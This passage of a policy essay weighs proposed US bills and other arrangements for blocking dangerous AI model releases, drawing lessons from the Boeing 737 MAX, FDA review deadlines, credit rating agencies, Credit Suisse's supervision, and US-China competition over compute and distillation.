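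Much would depend on the word "imminent". The bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a broad reading, A's model presents such a risk as soon as it can carry out the attack, even if no criminal has yet obtained it. But a court might require evidence that somebody was about to misuse it. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so the secretary and the judges would have to decide whether a 2 per cent chance of a disaster is enough.

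The penalties might also be too small. Defying an emergency order under FRONTIER would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, but a company with sales above $3.65 billion a year takes in more than that daily. If most of its sales came from the blocked model, it could pay the fine and still make money by defying the order. The bill makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably deter executives more than the fine.

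According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the only one of the three main Commerce Department bills to address the speed of the race directly. It would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or how much computing and other inputs the companies use. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Gan's model suggests that a common limit on speed would reduce risk much more than extra safety work alone. But most of SAFE's rules would take effect only after 18 months, long after A's three-month dispute had ended.

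Other proposals would give the decision to different parts of government. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new cabinet department to approve every advanced model, and they want to pause development of the most powerful ones until the department has staff and rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions, and giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a release, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

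### Who tells the secretary?

MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave much of the examination to private evaluators, which FRONTIER calls independent verification organisations. FRONTIER would have an under secretary in the Commerce Department license these evaluators and would require each very large developer to hire one. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

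FRONTIER sensibly addresses the worry that a private regulator will go easy on its clients. The under secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection. The evaluator can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make, so it has a reason to put problems in writing. But the developer still chooses its evaluator, and if no disaster occurs, the under secretary may never discover that the evaluator was lenient.

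The standard that evaluators apply would also allow competitive pressure to influence their decisions. They must judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill's definition does not specify which benefits count. Laboratory A could argue that keeping ahead of a rival country is a benefit, and an evaluator who accepted this would approve riskier models as the lead shrank.

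SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies instead. ARI also wants the government to do all the examining at first, because no healthy market of independent evaluators exists yet. If one emerged, each developer would eventually choose one evaluator for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The government would still do some examinations itself so that its staff could recognise poor work by the private firms.

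### After Trump v. Slaughter

All these evaluators would ultimately report to someone the president can dismiss. If Lutnick refused A's model and the president wanted it released, the president could replace him, and the new secretary could reverse the refusal. Dismissing a cabinet secretary is politically damaging, but it doesn't require a change in the law.

Congress used to limit presidents' control over regulators by setting up commissions whose members could be removed only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, without claiming any of those reasons. She sued, and in June 2026 the Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The constitutional argument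 against such protections is that the president holds the executive power and must be able to remove the people who exercise it. Officials who could order a company to withdraw its product would clearly be exercising that power, and the exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary role would not protect an AI regulator.

Rasser's design calls for an agency whose leaders have fixed terms. Congress could still write such terms into law, but after *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss a leader before the term ended. Rasser's other protections look more durable. Congress can fund an agency several years in advance and require written findings before any restriction takes effect or ends. A president could then replace the official, but lifting a restriction would still require someone to sign a document explaining why the danger had passed.

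Congress can also make dismissed officials hard to replace. Members of a commission normally need the Senate's approval, and the general law on temporary appointments does not let a president fill their seats with acting members. In January 2025, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left it with too few members to decide cases. If the same thing happened to an AI commission, A's model would stay off the market if the law required approval for every release, as in MONITOR's licensing approach, but could go on sale if the law allowed releases unless the commission blocked them. A licensing rule would therefore take away much of a president's reason to dismiss the members, although a paralysed commission would also hold back safe models and might not last long.

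FRONTIER lacks this protection. The secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the evaluators, without a Senate vote. This allows quick hiring, but the secretary could also quickly replace an under secretary whose conclusions the secretary disliked.

The Commerce Department faces pressure from its job of helping American companies sell their products, as well as from the president. Its record on chip exports has drawn criticism. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, according to a New York Times report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia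 holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but have not established that they did. Even if there was no wrongdoing, the episode suggests how much contact a regulated company can have with the department that would judge its models.

### What judges can protect

Anthropic's draft gives the final decision to a federal judge, who serves for life and whom the president cannot dismiss. No other proposal here gives the decision to someone as independent. The draft also bars every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to CNA. If Congress had passed it before June 2026, the Commerce Department would presumably have had to take its evidence about Fable 5 to court. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, as does any company that an administration might dislike.

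If the Commerce Department had to go to a judge first, A's model would stay available while the department prepared its case, and A might publish the weights before the judge ruled. ARI would instead let a senior official issue an emergency order that took effect at once but lapsed after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. This seems the better compromise when a release can't be reversed, since a mistaken order that nobody took to court would delay the company by three days.

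FRONTIER lets the secretary act first and gives the company an expedited hearing afterwards, where the secretary has to justify the order. The company can then go to the federal courts in Washington. The law would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration might try to get around this by saying an export control order rested on another national security concern.

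These procedures protect a company from a secretary who blocks too much, but they do far less about a secretary who fails to act. If the secretary never asks for an order against A, the judge has nothing to decide. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, American courts have also generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A president who wants A's model released therefore only needs the secretary to do nothing, and doesn't have to overrule a regulator or repeal a statute.

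FRONTIER offers a modest remedy by requiring the secretary to consider an emergency order when an evaluator makes a referral. The bill also provides for sending referrals to state attorneys general who have asked for them. A secretary who ignored a warning about A's model would know that other officials had seen it and could make the matter politically awkward, though only the secretary could issue the order.

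### The European Commission and California

The European Union gives similar powers to an authority that the American president can't dismiss. Its AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. FRONTIER's threshold is ten times as high.

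The Commission can demand documents and test a model, if necessary with outside experts. It can tell a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these instructions requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a fine fixed in dollars, the maximum grows with the company. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. Providers do not need approval before release, so the Commission would usually have to act against A's model after it had reached the European market. A could still use the model in its American offices.

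The AI Office, which does this work, is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and the commissioner in charge is also responsible for promoting Europe's technology industry. The office therefore has little formal independence from the Commission. But the Commission is fairly well protected from national governments. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so the first warning does not have to come from a politician or a competitor.

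A California state report of 16 November recommends letting officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate the incident. California cannot issue such orders now, and the recommendations need legislation to take effect.

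A governor does not answer to the president, so California could act when the commerce secretary would not. Suppose each authority has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to let A's dangerous model through. If their decisions were independent, the chance that both gave in would be 9 per cent. It would in fact be higher, because A would lobby both and both would face the same fears about foreign rivals. California also has its own reason to give in, since it would lose jobs and taxes if a laboratory left. Two authorities that can each block a release will also block more safe models than one.

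Congress could remove this second check. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred new state requirements in the same areas, though it did not mention emergency orders. An outline that Representative Trahan released on 19 November would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Hashim and colleagues report that neither MONITOR nor SAFE would override stronger state laws.

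### Too much power, or too little?

The Cato Institute worries about giving any official the power to decide when a model is safe enough to sell. It expects regulatory capture and political favouritism, and thinks retaliation especially likely because AI models produce speech. An administration could punish a company for what its model tells people about the president and cite safety as the reason. The June order and the insults that preceded it make this concern hard to dismiss. Yet Cato considers the present arrangement in some ways worse than formal licensing, which would at least involve public reasons and appeals. It wants Congress to write a law with clear limits that applies only to significant risks.

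Rasser starts from the same events but wants a permanent review agency. He answers the fear of capture by pointing out that, without such an agency, the government acted in June on one private company's unverified claim about another's product. This is a good argument for written procedures, but a president could still appoint loyalists to carry them out.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, notes that the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint would make the compulsory evaluation only as strong as CAISI's staffing. A legislature could weaken the evaluation by cutting the agency's budget, without changing the law. The institute also warns that Congress could override state laws long before the tests that the federal system relies on exist. It suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might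 be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The thresholds for a block are also high. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, CNA reports. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A secretary could still use the power, because it depends on foreseeable risk rather than past harm, but one who did not want to act could point out that no disclosed incident has been that large.

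Addressing either Cato's concern or Bullock's makes the other worse. A higher threshold for blocking a release makes it harder for a hostile administration to ban a company's model on a pretext, but easier for a friendly one to justify letting a dangerous model through. Publishing which test results would require a refusal would help with both problems, because the secretary would have less discretion to abuse. None of the bills could do this well until the tests improve.

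Congress may not get to choose among them soon. In September, Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would veto new rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin expects that winning them over would be hard, or would mean weakening a bill until it did little good. He thinks "kill switches" are among the measures that might attract such majorities. The kill-switch measure now before the House would not apply to Laboratory A's model until it had earned $500 million.

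## What happened to safety regulators in other competitive industries?

Amodei took the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model for a power to block AI releases. The FAA has long had the power to block new airliners. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and within about two years two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

### How a rivalry with Airbus reached the FAA

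The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month inquiry, describes the commercial pressure on Boeing. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. The next month, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told employees that he did not expect to respond by putting new engines on the existing 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

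The larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

The FAA could have caught this, but for more than 50 years it has relied on manufacturers' own employees to do much of its certification work because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. The arrangement is supposed to leave routine designs to the manufacturer and keep new or safety-critical ones for the agency, so the FAA's scrutiny of MCAS depended largely on how Boeing described it. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's staff planned to present it as an addition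 to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

The year before, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane, and hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful.

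These representatives were in an awkward position because Boeing paid them and the FAA relied on them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on at least two design questions, the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on another plane.

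The committee's report was written by one party's staff and deserves some caution. More worryingly, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both had followed the established process. The committee also accepted that the representatives broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent.

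After that first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the plane keep flying, relying on revised instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. When the second plane crashed in March 2019, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. The foreign authorities had less of their own reputation invested in the original approval, which probably helped them act sooner. This is an argument for letting more than one authority block a dangerous AI model.

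The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion by most estimates. Boeing had strong reason to fear a crash, but its managers did not believe one was likely. Such a danger restrains a company only if the company recognises it, and Laboratory A's managers could likewise underestimate the danger of a model they were in a hurry to sell.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, lets it fine managers who pressure them, and requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. Two months later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the FAA to implement the law without delay. The FAA accepted all 14 of the DOT Inspector General's recommendations, but the Inspector General doubted that the agency's existing structure could reliably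 identify the next serious problem at Boeing.

Congress later gave up one of these reforms under commercial pressure. The FAA had excused the MAX from carrying a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, partly because Boeing said installing one would cost too much. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying any more airliners without such a system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that date, and Boeing said it might cancel one of them. Congress lifted the deadline in return for other safety improvements.

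After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 planes a month. That cap is the closest thing in aviation to the SAFE bill's limit on how fast AI capabilities can grow. Planes leaving a factory are easy to count, but the limit on AI would need an agreed way to measure capabilities.

### Deadlines and fees at the US drug regulator

Drug companies and patients both press the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to work faster. A company loses sales every month that its drug is under review, and patients may die waiting for it. In the 1980s people with AIDS protested that the agency was too slow. Congress responded in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in exchange the agency agreed to target dates for its decisions.

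The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that these fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years, reports to companies on whether it has met its deadlines, and meets with the industry far more often than with the public. No single company can cut off the money, but the industry as a whole can regularly bargain with the agency over how quickly it should make decisions.

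The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency aimed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs.

Once the deadlines were in place, approvals bunched up just before them. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, to see whether the deadlines affected safety. The odds that a company would later have to withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, were 4.4 times as high. The first figure is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence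 interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

The difficulty of reviewing some drugs does not seem to fully explain the link between deadlines and safety problems. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs that had missed the deadline and received even more scrutiny. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these drugs should have had at least as many safety problems. FDA officials wrote to the journal that the data contained errors, and that the link was not statistically significant once they had corrected them. Daniel Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). The effect is probably real, but the original figures are too imprecise to show how large it is.

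Even if the effect is real, the deadlines weren't necessarily a mistake. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They put the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years of life. That is a good trade-off for medicines, because a bad approval harms a limited number of people before somebody notices. It would be a much worse one for an AI model that could cause a single enormous disaster.

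In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale if the agency did not object within 60 days. Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, while the company complained to her and her superiors. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. By the usual estimate, the drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States, where some women had received it as samples.

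In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked, as well as that they were safe. Outside panels then reassessed some 3,400 products already on the market and found that about 1,000 were ineffective. Requiring approval before sale had kept out a harmful drug and exposed useless ones that companies had sold for years. OpenAI's blueprint for AI resembles the 1960 rule, because a developer could release its model if the government's testers didn't finish in time.

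Drug companies usually have to show safety and efficacy in at least two controlled trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains, although the FDA increasingly accepts fewer or shorter trials and collects more evidence after approval. The companies pay for this research because they can't market a drug without it. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's strength to this power to keep drugs off the market, and contrasts it with fines, which are little more than a routine expense for very large technology companies. Boeing's 2015 settlement of a series of FAA enforcement cases was similarly small for a company of its size. It paid $12 million, or 0.015 per cent of its $80 billion gross profit over the five years in which most of the violations occurred.

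### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit rating agencies are private companies, but before 2008 they did a regulator's work. Many banks and pension funds could buy certain bonds only if an agency had rated them highly. The seller of the bonds chose and paid the agency. A bank selling bundles of mortgages could therefore engage in what economists call rating shopping, showing a planned deal to several agencies, comparing their preliminary opinions, and hiring the most generous.

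When sellers can shop for ratings, ratings become inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20 per cent chance of overrating a bond by mistake, independently of the others. A seller who has to accept the first opinion gets an inflated rating 20 per cent of the time. A seller who can ask all three and publish only the best gets one 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, of the time. Shopping is also more profitable for complicated products, because agencies disagree more about them.

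Moody's gave its top grade to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. We can't tell from that figure how much ratings shopping was to blame, because the agencies had also underestimated how far house prices might fall across the whole country at once.

Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz looked for more direct evidence in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) and found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if the sellers had withheld less favourable opinions. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found nearly the opposite for a more complicated product, repackaged bundles of debt. Top-rated slices defaulted more often when both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated them than when only one had.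 The paper attributes this to each agency raising its ratings above what its own model supported when its competitor was using more lenient assumptions.

The studies cover different securities and count different failures, so both may be right. The two problems they describe need different remedies, because making sellers publish every preliminary opinion would stop them from hiding the bad ones but would not stop an agency from softening its opinion to keep the client. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that ratings from the two established agencies became less accurate as a third, Fitch, gained business. This is evidence against Hadfield and Clark's hope that competing private regulators would improve the oversight of AI, at least where failures are rare and clients choose their own regulator.

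In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to complicated securities, so that sellers could no longer choose who rated them. The final law only required a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the proposal. Congress did set up an office to inspect the agencies and removed many references to ratings from federal rules, but sellers still choose and pay the agencies. FRONTIER would repeat that arrangement by letting an AI developer choose its evaluator.

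### What the Swiss supervisor knew about Credit Suisse

Bank supervisors watch a bank continuously instead of waiting for it to submit a product. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups, and another US agency permanently stations examiners inside banks. Supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend meetings. Their strongest powers are removing managers and closing the bank. Most of their findings are secret by law, which makes bankers more willing to be frank and avoids frightening depositors. Because of this secrecy, hardly anyone outside can tell when a bank is ignoring its supervisor.

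FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had this kind of access to Credit Suisse, one of the country's two giant banks. By its own account in *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), it carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that required action, 113 of which it considered high or critical risk. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Credit Suisse still had repeated scandals. Customers withdrew more than 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022, and in March 2023 the government arranged a hurried sale to UBS, the other giant.

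FINMA could have withdrawn the bank's licence or forced it to restructure, but it never used either power in time. It probably held back because depositors can leave a bank within hours, so an order severe enough to change the bank might have started the panic that FINMA was trying to prevent. It also had no power to impose fines, which left a wide gap between a reprimand the bank could tolerate and an order that might destroy it.

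A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in December 2024 put most of the blame on Credit Suisse's managers, but criticised FINMA for relaxing a capital requirement in 2017, which made the bank look sounder than it was. FINMA's failure differed from the FAA's because FINMA already knew a great deal about the bank when it granted the relief.

In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed letting FINMA, the financial regulator, impose fines, making named managers answerable for their areas, and requiring UBS to hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries. UBS objected that the capital rules would put it at a disadvantage to banks abroad. The reforms therefore also faced competitive pressure, from a bank even more important to Switzerland than Credit Suisse had been.

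An AI regulator may be better placed than FINMA in this respect. Delaying one model by three months is much less drastic than closing the company, so the regulator would have a severe order it could actually use. But a laboratory with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could tell the government that even a short delay threatened its survival, and the government would find it hard to check whether this was true.

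### Would an AI regulator be better placed?

Four notorious cases don't show that regulators generally give in. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the two MAX crashes extraordinary partly because flying had become much safer over the previous two decades. Many of the FDA's best decisions concern products that most people have never heard of, as would the refusals of a good AI regulator.

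Still, protection against dismissal, which American law now denies to most regulators, would have done little about any of these failures. The FAA and FINMA kept their legal powers throughout and became more accommodating without anyone dismissing their leaders. Boeing shaped what the FAA knew, and the drug industry's bargain with Congress determined how long the FDA had to decide. Bond sellers could take their business to another rating agency, and FINMA faced the likely consequences of its own strongest order. Funding from someone other than bond sellers might have helped the rating agencies, but the FAA gets its budget from Congress and still came to depend on Boeing for information.

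Somebody had usually noticed the danger. In 2015, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. FINMA's staff recorded hundreds of problems. These warnings did not lead to orders, either because they never reached an official who could act or because that official had reasons to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues' time limits for passing a concern upwards would do much more to get warnings to such an official than to make the official act.

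The other industries have settled tests, which AI lacks. Aviation has a four-second standard for a pilot's reaction, and Boeing's own simulator result clearly failed to meet it. The FAA would have understood that result if someone had passed it on. Drug reviewers can check whether patients who took a drug did better than those who did not, and investors eventually see which bonds default. Even if an evaluator reported everything about Laboratory A's power-grid model, the regulator would still have to judge how likely an attack was and how well the safeguards would work against people who had not yet tried to break them.

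An AI regulator would also have less time than regulators in other industries. Boeing took about five and a half years to get the MAX from launch to certification, and the FDA's standard review target of 10 months is longer than the useful life of some frontier models. Regulators in slower industries can revise their standards between products, but an AI regulator's new standard might be out of date before the next model arrived. This is a strong reason to examine a laboratory continuously, as bank supervisors do with banks, instead of starting afresh with each release.

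Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a regulator could assign 20 people to each with a staff of 100, fewer than the Federal Reserve assigned to its eight largest banks. It would be hard, though, to find 100 people who understood the models and did not expect to work for one of the laboratories afterwards. The FDA has a similar problem. AI Now Institute notes that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation, and that strict rules against such moves can make it harder to hire good people. But drug reviewers can move to many companies, while a specialist in frontier models has only a few likely employers and may have to refuse to approve a model from each of them.

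Blocking an AI release would also matter more to the government than blocking a drug. The FDA can reject one company's drug without raising fears that the country has lost its pharmaceutical industry. Boeing is a closer comparison, since it is the only American maker of large airliners and its main competitor is European. When its planes could not meet the 2022 deadline, Congress changed the law. A leading AI laboratory that had to wait for a regulator while a foreign rival caught up would probably ask Congress for similar help, and could do so at any time.

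## Can release authority survive competition between states?

Suppose an American regulator orders Laboratory A to hold back its power-grid model for three months, while Laboratory C, in China, keeps working. A common objection is that the order gives C three months, and that the president will see this and overrule the regulator. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is right.

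The race game with three laboratories supports the objection, because C released while A and B waited and got nothing. But in that game, a laboratory that delayed always lost the whole market. Between states, how much A loses by delaying depends on how far ahead it is and what it does while it waits.

### How much of a lead does a review use up?

Suppose A leads C by four months, or about 120 days, which is the low end of the AI Futures Project's range. If A stops all development during a 30-day review, C gains 30 days, a quarter of the lead. If A continues work on its next model at half speed, C gains 15 days, an eighth of the lead. If A continues at full speed, it keeps its whole research lead, but the reviewed model would be on sale for only three months, instead of four, before C's equivalent arrived.

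Repeated reviews could set a laboratory back much more than a single one. A laboratory that releases four models a year and stops work for a 30-day review of each loses 120 days a year, which is the entire lead. If it keeps working during the reviews, the delays don't add up, and every model, including the fourth, comes out 30 days late.

The table shows the share of a lead that A would lose if it stopped all work and C did not slow down.

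| A's lead | One 30-day stop | One three-month stop | Four 30-day stops in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 7 months | 14% | 43% | 57% |
| 13.5 months | 7% | 22% | 30% |

A government can also use a model that the public can't yet buy. American officials already test some models before release, and a ban on sales would not stop an intelligence agency from using A's model in the meantime. The objection is therefore much stronger against a body that halts training than against one that only delays releases and lets A keep using the model in-house.

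### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from public release, but American laboratories often keep their best models in-house for months, so the article adds two months to the estimate.

The gap would probably be wider if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, but there is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure. Chinese laboratories also gain by buying training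 data, which has become cheaper, by reading about new methods, and sometimes by theft.

ChinaTalk argues that delaying American releases might barely change the gap between American and Chinese laboratories, because the Chinese ones learn from released American models through distillation. If distillation is worth six months to Chinese laboratories, and American ones hold each model back for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. They would have to do more of their own research while the American laboratories waited.

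This argument is weaker if American laboratories can stop distillation by other means. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic reports early evidence that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, delaying a release would keep little more from C. But C would also fall further behind, so a three-month delay would use up a smaller share of A's lead. ChinaTalk doubts that the problem is solved, partly because resellers still offer access to Claude in China and partly because a model's coding actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

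Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more than delayed releases would. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth about 3.25 months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their 13-month advantage would shrink to just under 10. Distillation would still give 6.5 months back to China, so the actual lead would fall by half, to a little over three months. Giving up three-quarters would erase it. ChinaTalk expects restrictions of this kind to remove a good part of the lead but not all of it, which seems right for moderate restrictions.

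Most safety rules require much less than a complete pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. The estimate excludes a complete pause, which most of its supporters want China to join.

The first half of the objection is therefore often exaggerated. A single review uses up little of a seven-month lead, so a government with that lead has no strong reason to overrule it. But a president might still do so because of the common belief that any delay helps China, and A would have good reason to encourage that belief.

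### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese laboratories have won customers abroad largely by publishing their models' weights, a practice that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls their "secret sauce". The best open-weight models therefore trail the best closed ones by roughly as much as China trails the United States. Using a different comparison, Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by only about three months on average.

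A release authority has almost no control over published weights. An American regulator has no power over a foreign developer that publishes them, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Users can also train a copy further to remove the developer's safeguards. Refusing to approve the model for sale would not deter a criminal who wants to use it to attack a power grid.

This limits how long a refusal can help. If C publishes a model as capable as A's seven months after A finished, the regulator can keep that capability from criminals for at most seven months, however independent it is. If nobody fixes the flaws that criminals could exploit, the refusal only postpones an attack. But A could use those months to give its model to power companies and software makers, so that they could find and fix the flaws before C's model reached everyone.

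### Access to customers and access to chips

A country can require foreign laboratories that sell there to follow its rules, as the European Union's AI Act already does. Z.AI, a Chinese company, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An American regulator could therefore order Amazon to remove any that had not passed the regulator's tests. Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body would cover models from every country, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how it would compel Chinese developers to submit them.

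A rule limiting market access restrains companies that want paying customers. It would protect A from losing American customers to an untested Chinese rival, which might make A more willing to accept the regulator. But A could still lose customers in other countries, and the rule would not affect private copies of published weights.

Control of chips affects what C can build. Anthropic calls computing the most important ingredient of frontier models and wants democracies to keep their lead in it, though it competes with the Chinese laboratories and would benefit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is an American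 company. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy with a licence. He said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

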